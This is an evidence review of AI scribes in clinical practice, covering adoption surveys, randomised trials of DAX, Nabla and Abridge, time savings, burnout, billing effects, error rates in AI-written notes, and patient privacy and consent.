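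The NHS survey gives more support to the paperwork explanation. Lagonsin reports that 75% of respondents saw the most value in AI for general administration, slightly more than for letters or notes, and that two thirds also found it useful for following up patients. What people value in a tool is better evidence of why they adopted it than how often they use it, but people often discover what a tool is good for after they start using it. Respondents could evidently pick several answers, so the 75% figure doesn't show how many were drawn to AI mainly by administration.

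### How much "mainly" can bear

Wolters Kluwer's survey on unauthorised tools is the only one of these that asked clinicians directly for their main reason for using AI. Only about 38 clinicians gave one, and the most common was a faster workflow, which can mean quicker answers as well as quicker notes.

Some clinicians also use AI because someone else made it easy. Zhang reports that Canada Health Infoway, a publicly funded organisation, offered more than 10,000 primary care clinicians a free scribe licence for a year. Hospitals' reasons for buying AI tools are better documented than clinicians' reasons for using them. According to HIT Consultant, 81% of hospital technology chiefs in a 2025 survey said their top priority for AI was to reduce clinicians' burden by automating administration. Paperwork may therefore have driven a good deal of adoption by leading employers to buy AI tools, rather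 than by leading clinicians to act ahead of their employers.

National comparisons don't show a simple link between burnout and adoption either. Zhang reports that New Zealand had the highest share of primary care physicians using AI in 2025 (55%), followed by Canada (46%). The United States had the highest burnout rate of the ten countries but a lower rate of AI use than New Zealand or Canada. Canada fits Heidi's account, since about half of its family physicians name administrative tasks as the main source of strain. Ten countries are too few to rule out that account, and differences in price or regulation could hide a real effect.

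Heidi's argument from years in practice is also inconclusive. Doctors in training are less burned out than other physicians, and the newest clinicians in Heidi's survey were less likely to use AI daily than the most experienced, which fits the idea that burnout drives adoption. But AMA's *Mid-career physicians report higher burnout rates* reports that burnout peaks mid-career, and Heidi has published daily use only for the least and most experienced clinicians. If clinicians with 11 to 20 years in practice used AI most, that would favour burnout over decades of accumulated paperwork as the explanation.

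It is very plausible that clinicians adopted AI scribes mainly to escape paperwork, because drafting notes is what a scribe is for. Some may care more about looking at the patient instead of the screen, a benefit Heidi advertises with the line "Restore eye contact with your patients". For AI in general, paperwork is a leading motive, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main one, and the AMA's figures suggest that medical knowledge is a strong competing motive. The claim that burnout drives adoption is weaker still, because none of these surveys shows that burned-out clinicians took up AI sooner or more often than their colleagues. A survey could test this by including a burnout scale and asking each user for the main reason they first tried AI.

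## Whether AI scribes save time and reduce burnout

In Heidi's survey, 73% of respondents say AI helps them sustain a longer, more manageable career. This is the survey's strongest claim about the benefits of AI, and it is partly a forecast, because a 45-year-old GP can't yet know when she will retire. The survey also couldn't reach anyone who had tried AI and left the profession anyway. If the claim is true, the most likely reason is that AI scribes save time, which makes clinicians less exhausted and therefore less likely to quit or cut their hours. Researchers have tested the effects on time and exhaustion in randomised trials, but there is very little evidence about quitting.

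### Why before-and-after studies of volunteers overstate the benefit

The easiest way to test a scribe is to survey clinicians before and after they use it. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports a study that did this with 263 physicians and advanced practice clinicians (nurse practitioners and physician assistants) in six health systems. After 30 days, the burnout rate had fallen from 51.9% to 38.8%.

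The scribe may have caused much of that fall, but some of it would probably have happened anyway. Suppose a GP's exhaustion score varies between 2 and 4 over a year and averages 3. She is most likely to volunteer for a study of time-saving software in a month when her score is 4. Thirty days later it will probably be closer to 3, with or without a scribe. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Volunteers also tend to hope that the tool will work, which can bias their answers, and those who disliked it may skip the second questionnaire.

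Clinicians' hopes don't affect software logs, but the logs can still mislead if clinicians without a scribe are getting faster too. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review, describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users cut their time on notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per consultation, a saving of 30 seconds. Colleagues without a scribe went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes over the same period, a saving of 18 seconds, so only about 12 of the 30 seconds can be credited to the scribe.

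A comparison group like this removes the general trend, but doctors who choose a scribe may still differ from those who don't. Randomly choosing which volunteers get the scribe solves this problem, because both groups then contain about as many exhausted, hopeful and slow-typing doctors, and both should drift back towards their averages at the same rate.

Hospitals sometimes dislike leaving half the volunteers without the tool. A stepped-wedge trial gives it to everyone but draws lots for when each person starts. With three waves, its simplest form looks like this:

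| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | No scribe | Scribe | Scribe | Scribe |
| Wave 2 | No scribe | No scribe | Scribe | Scribe |
| Wave 3 | No scribe | No scribe | No scribe | Scribe |

If a flu season made everyone busier in period 2, researchers could measure the extra work in the second and third waves and allow for it when judging the first. They can also compare each clinician with her own earlier results. But everyone has a scribe by the last period, so the design can't show whether a benefit lasts for years.

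In both designs, the doctors volunteered, so they may not be typical. A trial can measure how much a scribe helps doctors who wanted one, but the benefit may be smaller for those who didn't.

### The trials at UCLA and Wisconsin

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial of 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Researchers randomly assigned a third of them to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third to a scribe called Nabla and a third to their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months, from November 2024 to January 2025.

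The second trial, at the University of Wisconsin's health system, used the stepped-wedge design. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) describe how 48 physicians and 18 advanced practice clinicians started using the scribe Abridge in three randomly chosen waves. The hospital and a federal grant paid for the trial, and Abridge contributed nothing.

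| | UCLA, DAX | UCLA, Nabla | Wisconsin, Abridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 238 across three groups | 238 across three groups | 66 in three waves |
| Share of visits or notes that used the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% | median of 71% |
| Change in documentation time | −1.7% (−9.4% to +5.9%) | −9.5% (−17.2% to −1.8%) | −0.34 hours per eight-hour day (−0.43 to −0.25) |
| Change in exhaustion or burnout score, in points | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.44 (−0.62 to −0.25) |

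The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. If an interval includes zero, chance could explain the result. Nabla and Abridge therefore saved time, while DAX had no detectable effect. The intervals for Nabla and DAX overlap a good deal, so these results don't prove that Nabla is better than DAX.

The Wisconsin time figure excludes the most extreme 0.5% of observations, which the team regarded as artefacts of converting everyone's hours to a standard day. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives the saving as 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes. The Wisconsin burnout figure comes from *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review that appears to take it from this trial.

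Both trials used parts of the same questionnaire, on scales that span four points, so their burnout results are roughly comparable. UCLA's figures cover only exhaustion, while Wisconsin's also include feeling detached from patients and colleagues. The UCLA team also used the Mini Z, on which a higher score is better. Compared with the control group, DAX users gained 2.83 points and Nabla users gained 2.69, each about 7% of the scale's range.

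In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, and the share with high professional fulfilment rose from 25.8% to 41.5%. These seem to be results from before and after the scribe, with the weaknesses of such comparisons. The trial's analysis, which allowed for changes over time, confirmed the improvement in exhaustion, but Cheng (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, reports that fulfilment did not improve significantly. A before-and-after study of the same 66 people might have reported that fulfilment rose by nearly 16 percentage points.

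The third Wisconsin wave also began the trial more burned out than the other two, scoring 2.74 against 2.36 and 2.33. With only about 22 people in each wave, chance can easily produce a gap like that. The gap could have distorted the result if the trial had compared the waves only once, but the researchers could also compare each clinician's later scores with their starting score.

Physicians with DAX saved no measurable time, yet their exhaustion fell at least as much as it did among those with Nabla, which is hard to explain if scribes relieve exhaustion by saving time. Checking a draft may take less effort than writing a note from memory, even if it takes as long, and DAX users did report a lower workload, by 39.9 points on a scale of 0 to 400. But the physicians also knew which group they were in. Those who got a scribe may have felt supported, and those who volunteered but didn't get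 one may have been disappointed. Burnout scores are self-reported, so they are more prone to this bias than the logs.

### How strong the trial evidence is

Czajkowski, Breimer and colleagues (2026), a team at a Swedish public centre for assessing medical technology, searched for randomised trials of ambient scribes up to December 2025. Their paper, *A Systematic Review Comparing Ambient Scribes and Conventional Documentation Methods*, found four, all American. They rated two as having an unacceptably high risk of bias because of severe problems with randomisation, and the other two as having a high risk.

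The UCLA trial was the largest of the four, which did not include the Wisconsin trial. The other three all tested DAX, one on 45 clinicians in a community health system, one on 24 family medicine clinicians and one on 23 paediatricians. The paediatricians had room to reduce their after-hours work and time on notes, and the organisers of the family medicine trial invited the clinicians most likely to benefit. Both groups were therefore more likely than the average clinician to gain from a scribe.

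The reviewers mainly complain that none of the four trials reported documentation time that included editing the AI's draft before signing it. This matters more if doctors edit in the scribe company's own app, because a patient record system's log would normally capture only corrections made in the record itself. If many UCLA physicians corrected their notes in the app, the true time saving with Nabla is below 9.5%.

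None of the trials clearly defined "usual" documentation either. Paul Lukac, who led the UCLA trial, told the reviewers that physicians there still mostly write their own notes. In Sweden, doctors usually dictate and a medical secretary types the note, so an AI scribe would replace different work. In Wisconsin, 12 of the 66 clinicians had used human scribes before the trial.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reviews 13 studies of AI scribes, most of them about Abridge or DAX. Its pooled results show less burnout with scribes, but the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall includes no effect. Even the average effect on documentation time was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

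The evidence that scribes reduce exhaustion among volunteers over a few months is still fairly good. Two trials at separate institutions, with three products in total, had results in the same direction. The evidence would be much stronger if a trial had included clinicians who were indifferent to AI and followed them for a year.

### Larger studies without random assignment

Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, studied 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres between June 2023 and August 2025. The saving of 16 minutes a day that RheumNow reported comes from this study. The centres gave 1,809 of the clinicians an AI scribe, and at four centres clinicians chose whether to have one. The researchers compared the change in adopters' times with the change in the other clinicians' times.

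For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (13.7 to 18.3). The saving differed greatly between groups:

| Group of adopters | Minutes saved on documentation per eight scheduled hours |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 16.0 |
| Primary care | 26.9 |
| Medical specialties | 12.5 |
| Surgical specialties | 7.0 |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | 27.3 |
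| Used it less, or amount of use unknown | 9.8 |

Trainee doctors appeared to save 94 minutes, but only 37 of them had a scribe.

In the last two rows of the table, the heavy users may have saved more time because their consultations suit the software, so the others might not save 27 minutes even if they used their scribes more. A GP who hears a clear story from one patient at a time will find a scribe more useful than a surgeon whose notes mostly describe what she saw. The heavy users also spent longer on notes to begin with, so they had more time to save. UCSF, the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, found a similar pattern in its own study. Physicians there widely considered scribes valuable, but the measured savings went mostly to those who had been spending the most time on documentation.

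Rotenstein and colleagues write that only about 32% of adopters used the scribe in half or more of their visits. That figure counts the 452 adopters without usage data as if they had used it in fewer than half. Among the 1,357 adopters with usage data, the share was about 43%.

*Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* summarises a June 2026 study of more than 198,000 emergency department encounters at four sites. Physicians used an AI scribe in 4.3% of encounters and a human scribe in 8%. Human scribes saved a median of 3.3 minutes per note, compared with 1.6 minutes for AI scribes. The AI scribes also produced longer notes.

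*AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) reported the same combination in November. It described a study that linked AI scribes to a modest reduction in median documentation time and to longer notes.

Longer notes can be better if the extra words record something useful, but they also take colleagues longer to read. Suppose an AI-written note is 100 words longer than the doctor's own would have been, and three colleagues each read it at 200 words a minute. Together they spend an extra minute and a half, almost exactly what an emergency physician saves by using the scribe. None of the time savings described here account for this extra reading, which is done by people who may not have a scribe themselves.

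Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, describes an October study at a health system in Philadelphia. Scribe users there finished their notes up to 39% sooner and cut their after-hours work by up to 16.6%. These figures are the best results, not typical ones. Advanced practice clinicians (nurse practitioners and physician assistants) got back 2.5 times as much time per day as physicians. In the five-centre study, they saved about twice as much documentation time as senior physicians, so two separate sources suggest that they benefit most.

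### From percentages to minutes

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time to write a note fell by 41 seconds in the trial's Nabla group, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. It also fell by 18 seconds in the group without a scribe, so the net reduction was 23 seconds per visit.

A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would therefore save just under eight minutes. Given the trial's uncertainty, the true figure could be anywhere from under two minutes to about 15.

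This is an average over all visits, including the 70% in which Nabla users didn't use the scribe. If all of the saving came from the other 30%, each visit with the scribe saved about 78 seconds, and a doctor who used it for all 20 patients could save 26 minutes. That is probably optimistic, since physicians presumably chose the visits where they expected the scribe to help most, but it is close to the 27 minutes that the heavy users at the five centres saved.

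| Source | Minutes saved on documentation per day |
|---|---|
| UCLA trial, Nabla, at 20 visits | about 8 |
| Five centres, all adopters | 16 |
| Wisconsin trial | about 20 |
| Five centres, use in at least half of visits | 27 |
| Heidi's campaign | 59, described as time "recovered" |

Heidi's figure is more than twice the highest of the others. Its product could be unusually good, or the company may count time saved on more than documentation. It may also have looked only at its keenest users, or asked clinicians to estimate their own savings. If there was no comparison group, the figure would also include any improvement that would have happened anyway, which at UCLA made up 18 of the 41 seconds.

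*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports even larger savings in a Canadian study in which primary care clinicians saw simulated patients. Documentation took up 36.3% of a consultation without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a reduction of 69.1%. In real clinics the reduction is nearer 10%. Part of the gap must come from how often doctors use the software, because participants in a simulation use the scribe whenever the researchers ask, while the UCLA physicians used theirs in about one visit in three. Even in the simulation, consultations overall were not significantly shorter.

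### Where the saved time goes

Most doctors in these studies don't seem to go home 16 minutes earlier when they save 16 minutes on notes. At the five centres, adopters' after-hours record work fell by only 3.1 minutes, which could be due to chance. In Wisconsin it fell by about 11 minutes, but the result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed outliers. Some groups at the five centres had larger, statistically significant falls, of about 20 minutes among advanced practice clinicians and about six among women.

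Some of the time saved on documentation goes into other work in the record. At the five centres, documentation time fell by 16.0 minutes, but total time in the record fell by only 13.4 minutes. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent the difference checking notes for accuracy, answering patients' messages or looking through test results, although the study didn't measure this.

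Some of the saved time also goes into seeing patients. Adopters had 0.49 more visits a week than they would have had otherwise. Average visits fell in both groups over the study, but they fell less among adopters, so the scribe seems to have slowed a decline. Adopters had about 28 visits a week before they got the scribe. If each visit takes half an hour, that makes 14 scheduled hours and a saving of about 28 minutes a week on notes. Half an extra visit would take up about 15 of those minutes. The proportion stays the same if appointments are shorter or longer, so roughly half of the saving may have gone into extra appointments. In the emergency departments, neither human nor AI scribes increased the number of patients that physicians saw per hour.

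Time saved on documentation can also go into the consultation itself. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), trained observers timed nine clinicians at a Singapore hospital through 169 consultations, with and without a scribe that the hospital had built. Direct observation avoids the problem of logs missing editing time. Documentation took 4.5 minutes with the scribe and 5.3 without it. The total time per patient, including preparation and notes, barely changed, but clinicians spent 77.1% of the consultation looking at the patient, up from 69.6% without the scribe.

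The study included only nine clinicians, all experienced users of the tool, so it is weak evidence about doctors in general. But it offers a plausible explanation for the DAX puzzle. A doctor may find an equally long working day less tiring if she spends more of it talking to patients and less of it typing while they talk. For Heidi's claim about longer careers, that could matter more than eight or 16 minutes.

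When managers decide how clinicians should use the time a scribe saves, they are partly making a staffing decision. None of the five centres required clinicians to book extra patients in return for a scribe. A hospital that did so would probably get more appointments, but its clinicians might get less relief from exhaustion. No trial discussed here has tested scribes under that condition.

### Effects on billing

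American clinicians who use an AI scribe bill slightly more. Rotenstein and colleagues put the increase at $167 a month per adopter (between $87 and $248), based on 2025 fees from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. That is about $79 for each additional visit, so the extra visits alone could account for the increase. The researchers also suggest that a scribe's fuller notes may justify billing the same visit at a higher level.

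UCSF found higher productivity and revenue among its own scribe users, who were voluntary early adopters. The study raises the same question of whether the increase came from more services or fuller coding. If doctors treat more patients, insurers are paying for additional care, but if doctors only document the same treatment more fully, insurers pay more for the same care, although the old bills may have been too low.

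The Wisconsin team had professional coders rate how well the diagnosis codes on the bill matched the text of 6,110 notes. Notes written with Abridge scored 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for notes written by people. Better matching makes bills more accurate, which can raise or lower the amount charged.

An increase of $167 a month would cover Heidi's paid plans, which cost $66 to $100 in 2025, but not the $500 to $600 a month that one American physician told KLAS other scribes charge. Wisconsin's health system saved more by cutting its use of virtual scribes (people who write the notes remotely). As it extended Abridge to 556 clinicians, the number using virtual scribes fell from 250 to 35, and annual costs fell by $4.4 million. Few hospitals outside the United States could repeat that, because few have an expensive human scribe service to cut.

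### Evaluations of Heidi's own product

The randomised trials tested DAX, Nabla and Abridge, and the five centres used DAX, Abridge and Ambience. None of these results comes from Heidi's scribe, which works in much the same way and may well have similar effects. But the UCLA trial shows that a doctor can't infer one product's time savings from another's.

*Heidi Health 2025*, a KLAS report (Van Wagenen and Partridge, 2025), is favourable to Heidi. It is based on interviews with 17 people at 16 American organisations, which KLAS chose from a list of 68 supplied by Heidi. KLAS says the list included all of Heidi's eligible American customers, so the company doesn't seem to have picked only satisfied ones. But 52 of the 68 organisations don't appear in the results, and the more satisfied customers may have been more willing to talk.

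All 16 organisations said they would buy the product again. They gave Heidi an A+ for support and for value for money, a B for having the functions they needed, and a C+ for connecting to their record systems, though only nine of them rated the connection. One physician said the whole practice had not adopted Heidi because of the missing connection. A chief medical officer complained that updates sometimes disrupted the templates staff had set up. Heidi's overall score was 93.4 out of 100, and the average for scribes in 2025 was 93.3.

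Several customers described large time savings. One director reported a "dramatic reduction" in documentation time and said doctors were going home earlier. But KLAS didn't time anyone, and some of the people it quotes are managers, who may be judging by what their staff tell them. KLAS warns that its data include strong opinions that "should not be interpreted as actual facts", and Van Wagenen and Partridge add that the findings aren't conclusive for all of Heidi's customers. The report is good evidence that Heidi's American customers like the product about as much as other customers like theirs, but it doesn't show how many minutes the product saves. It also doesn't cover Australia, Britain, New Zealand or Canada.

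The contract in the English Midlands would be a good opportunity to test whether AI scribes save time and reduce burnout, because the trusts there are already starting at different times. If NHS England randomized the order in which the remaining trusts start and collected logs from every trust, including those still waiting, it would have a stepped-wedge trial of Heidi at little extra cost. It is too late to do this in New Zealand's emergency departments, because Heidi already counts them all as customers.

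### Whether clinicians stay longer

None of the studies described here measured whether clinicians with a scribe stayed in their jobs, so none directly tests the 73% claim. The closest evidence comes from interviews with ten of the 66 participants after the Wisconsin trial. Afshar and Baumann report that nearly all of the ten said they would "be disappointed or consider leaving" if they lost the software. Being disappointed is very different from considering leaving, and the summary doesn't show how many people had each reaction. Doctors who say they might resign over software also usually don't. The ten were heavy users, and seven of them were very positive about the tool.

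Short follow-up is one limitation of the evidence. The UCLA trial lasted two months, and the most reliable estimates from the five centres extend only five months past adoption, both short periods in a career that can last 40 years. Even if a scribe reduces exhaustion in the first few months, the effect could fade as the novelty wears off or as managers fill the saved time with appointments.

The other obstacle is that few clinicians leave in any one year. If, hypothetically, 8% normally left each year and a scribe reduced that to 6%, which would be a big success, researchers would need about 2,500 clinicians in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 8% a year, only about three of the 238 physicians in UCLA's trial would have left during it.

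The 73% figure may still reflect how respondents feel, and it fits the trials' finding that volunteers with a scribe become less exhausted. But some of the 73% may have been thinking of a chatbot that answers clinical questions, and the trials don't show whether such a chatbot makes a clinician's career more manageable.

Hospitals could test the claim with the records they already keep of when each clinician received a scribe and when each one resigned or reduced their hours. A group as large as the one at the five centres, followed for a year or two, would probably be big enough to show a difference of the size in the example. However, clinicians who choose a scribe may be the ones who were already planning to stay.

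## Errors in AI-written notes, privacy and patients' consent

An AI scribe that saves a GP eight minutes a day can still put something false in a patient's record. Heidi's respondents seem well aware of this, as Heidi reports that 68% named hallucinations and accuracy as a concern, ahead of patient privacy (59%), over-reliance (47%) and the erosion of clinical judgement (41%). In the summary of the report, Firmin-Guion gives 70% instead of 68%. Heidi doesn't explain the difference, but it is too small to matter.

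Even so, 56% felt confident that AI tools are "safe and adequately regulated". That wording combines two questions, so a physiotherapist who trusts her scribe but doubts that anyone regulates it has no good answer. The 68% who were worried and the 56% who were confident add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents were both. The two views are compatible, because a GP can see hallucinations as the main danger of a scribe and still trust herself to catch them.

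The order was different in the NHS survey, where Lagonsin reports that privacy came first (35%), followed by over-reliance (30%) and accuracy (28%). The global sample had far more frequent users than the NHS one, which may explain the difference. People who read AI-written notes every day have seen the mistakes, while people who have barely used AI have mostly heard warnings about patients' data. When asked what regulators should put first, NHS staff most often chose clear accountability when AI contributes to clinical decisions (35%).

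### How a note goes wrong

The most notorious error is the invented statement. Bala (2026) describes a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which a scribe wrongly wrote that a woman had diabetes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial scribes and found that two wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had examined the patient. In one consultation, the doctor said aloud that an examination was impossible, but the note still described the rash.

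AI-written notes can omit important information. One scribe in the same test recorded a doctor's advice about gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis, so a colleague reading the note would not know what the advice was for.

A scribe can also attribute words to the wrong person, especially when relatives, interpreters or staff are in the room. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. Another draft included a discussion of someone else's chemotherapy, because a nurse had come in with a message.

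AI scribes can get drug names wrong because many are rare words that sound like other words. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch-speaking cardiologists report that their scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg", which means plant care. A plausible substitute is more dangerous than an obvious error like this. Fox and colleagues found that one scribe replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Another scribe halved a dose of paracetamol.

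Fox and colleagues also found many notes that recorded planned actions as already done. One doctor asked for a heart tracing that reception had yet to book, but the note recorded it as performed that day. If the tracing then never took place, a colleague who relied on the note would have no reason to follow it up.

### How often notes contain errors

Published error rates run from about 1% to nearly 100%, mainly because researchers count different things. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-affiliated 2025 study in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. The share of notes with a hallucination would be higher, because each note has many sentences. If a note has 20 sentences and each has an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that the note contains at least one is 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%. In practice,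 errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower that share.

| Study | What researchers checked | Counted per | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 study cited by Fox and colleagues | 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes | Sentence | 1.47% had a hallucination |
| UC Davis pilot, 2024 | 356 notes on real patients | Note | 18% had an omission, 11.5% a hallucination |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from three unnamed scribes, 2026 | Note | 31.3% had at least one verified error |
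| Ontario procurement test | 20 approved scribes, two recordings each | Product | 12 recorded the wrong drug, nine hallucinated |

The UC Davis figures come from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. According to Bala, 94.7% of the notes had no serious errors. This is the best evidence from real patients, but the physicians could report only the errors they noticed.

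Fox and colleagues used an AI model to find errors instead of relying on what the doctor noticed. They put the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the three scribes, and the model searched the resulting notes. It flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to pursue. The same model and one from another company then tried to reject each possible error, with a third model settling disagreements, and 618 remained. A doctor on the team upheld 20 of 21 of these in a blind check, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

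However, the researchers had mixed 13 rejected candidates into these two checks, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. Either the AI reviewers threw out real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with anything flagged. The instructions also made a large difference. When the team told the same model to be lenient, it accepted 79% of a sample of candidates instead of 9.3%. The share of sampled notes counted as containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

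The 31.3% therefore reflects a strict standard. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, so some of the errors were invented names and dates that a scribe with access might have got right. Without those, the rate falls to 24.8%. Fox also works at Composo, which sells software for evaluating AI, and so has an interest in showing that AI needs evaluating. But the researchers published their instructions and all 618 findings, which makes the work easier to check than most vendors' studies.

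Ontario's procurement agency gave each bidder two simulated recordings and had medical professionals assess the resulting notes. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario (2026) reviewed their comments on the 20 AI scribes that won approval. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six did so in both, so 23 of the 40 notes (58%) had such omissions. The agency gave accuracy only 4% of the marks, compared with 30% for a presence in Ontario, so a company could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval.

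Critics say the Ontario test is out of date. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) quotes the consultant Will Falk, who argued that better systems had appeared since. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025. The objection is fair for the exact figures, but Fox and colleagues tested their scribes in June and August 2026 and found the same kinds of error. The bidders also produced their notes offline, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

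Clinicians make mistakes in their own notes as well. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations. UW Medicine describes an independent comparison by the US Veterans Health Administration, in which 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers worked from recordings of five standardised visits. Thirty raters, who didn't know which notes were which, scored the human ones higher in every case. But the human note-takers only had to listen and write, while a GP has to examine the patient and think about treatment at the same time.

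None of these results is attributed to Heidi's scribe. Fox and colleagues don't identify the three products in their study, so Heidi's could be one of them.

### What a clinician's check catches

Vendors and regulators both rely on the clinician to read the draft and correct it. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an October 2026 analysis of official guidance on scribes, finds that checking by clinicians is the central safeguard in these documents. The main weakness of this safeguard is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces. Bala similarly argues, about the UC Davis result, that people are tempted to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right.

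Omissions are also much harder to spot than invented details. The GP who saw the woman with the painful knee could read the invented line about previous injuries and delete it. If the draft had instead left out what the patient said about her knee locking, the GP would have had to remember it unprompted, perhaps at six in the evening after 25 other patients. A doctor who types her own notes can forget things too, but she has at least gone through the consultation once in her head.

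*For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Human checking may remove a smaller share of errors from AI scribes' notes, because a language model's mistakes usually read well and so are harder to spot than misheard words, which often make a sentence nonsensical.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a small test of AI-drafted discharge notes, though the software was not a scribe. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, five removed the false statement and the least experienced left it in. The drafts also contained six omissions, but when the physicians wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the same items 58% of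 the time. Some omissions that auditors count as errors may be details that doctors don't think are worth writing down.

In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of 141 British GPs who used scribes said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation. About 41% corrected nearly every note, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. The GPs who made few corrections may have had simpler consultations or better software. They may also have missed errors, which a survey can't detect because respondents can only report the errors they notice.

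Clinicians may miss errors in AI-written notes. In a vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. Some of the reviewer's flags were probably false alarms, so the clinicians did not necessarily miss three-quarters of the errors.

At Heidi's scale, even a modest error rate would affect many notes. The company reports about 2.7 million patient interactions a week. If each produced a note and 5.3% of the drafts had a serious error, as at UC Davis, about 143,000 drafts a week would have one. If clinicians then removed 88% of the errors, as in the speech-recognition research, about 17,500 notes with a serious error would still enter patients' records each week. That is about one in 150, so a GP who signs 100 notes a week would sign one with a serious error about every week and a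 half. Both rates come from other products and could be far from Heidi's, but even a fifth of that total would be about 3,500 notes a week.

A second AI model could in principle check the first model's notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to *One note in three*, finds that AI reviewers are good at confirming what a note contains but close to guessing when they have to spot omissions, which is where tired clinicians most need help.

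Clinicians short of time could at least start with the riskiest parts of the note. In the test by Fox and colleagues, the largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication lists, and the second largest the patient's name or sex. An examination section in a note of a telephone call is also suspect. The Ontario auditor recommended that scribes require doctors to confirm they have reviewed each note. This would record who was responsible, but a hurried doctor could still confirm a note without reading it.

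Patients catch some errors themselves. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), from Healthwatch, the official body that represents patients in England, includes the story of a patient who found a false diagnosis in an AI-written summary. The patient was a healthcare professional, and someone without that training might have believed the diagnosis.

### Where the recording goes

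A recording of a consultation captures everything people say, including details the doctor might leave out of a typed note, such as a relative's name or a patient's remarks about her marriage. Most AI scribes send this material to the servers of a company with which the patient has no contract, and the patient usually doesn't know who can see it.

For *Off the Record*, a 2026 report on scribes in Australia, the campaign group Digital Rights Watch wrote to seven scribe companies about the models they used and how they handled data. Only Heidi and Silknote replied. None of the Australian vendors the group reviewed disclosed which AI models their products used. Some scribes send data overseas, where privacy protection may be weaker. According to AusDoc's *Patients should have the right to refuse AI scribes ‘without retaliation’*, Heidi said that it did not use consultation data to fine-tune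 language models or for other commercial purposes. That assurance is useful and more than most of its competitors gave, but patients cannot verify it.

Buyers don't always verify such assurances either. Of the 20 scribes approved in Ontario, 11 came from companies that hadn't submitted an independent security report or certificate, and five from companies that hadn't submitted assessments of privacy and security threats. The agency took the companies' word that they kept the data in Canada.

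The Ontario auditor also describes a breach in September 2024. A former hospital employee had used an AI transcription tool that the hospital hadn't approved. The tool recorded a meeting at which staff discussed patients, then automatically sent the notes to current and former employees. No hacker was involved, and nobody seems to have meant any harm. An employer can prevent this kind of accident by controlling which tools have access to its meetings. The case is a concrete example of the risk from unauthorised AI, but it doesn't show how common such accidents are.

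Privacy fears can affect care even if no data leaks. In an April 2026 YouGov survey of 4,039 adults, commissioned by Healthwatch, 48% said they would be comfortable with an AI scribe at a routine health check. Only 29% would be comfortable with one when discussing sexual health, 28% for mental health and 23% for domestic abuse. If a patient doesn't mention violence at home because an AI scribe is recording, the doctor's notes will lack that information even if they accurately reflect the conversation. However, the survey measured comfort, not what patients withhold.

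### Whether patients are open to AI

In Heidi's global survey, 75% of clinicians said their patients are open to AI. Similarly, 70% of NHS staff said patients are positive about it. Both figures reflect respondents' impressions of patients, but Pennic reported the 75% as patients' own view.

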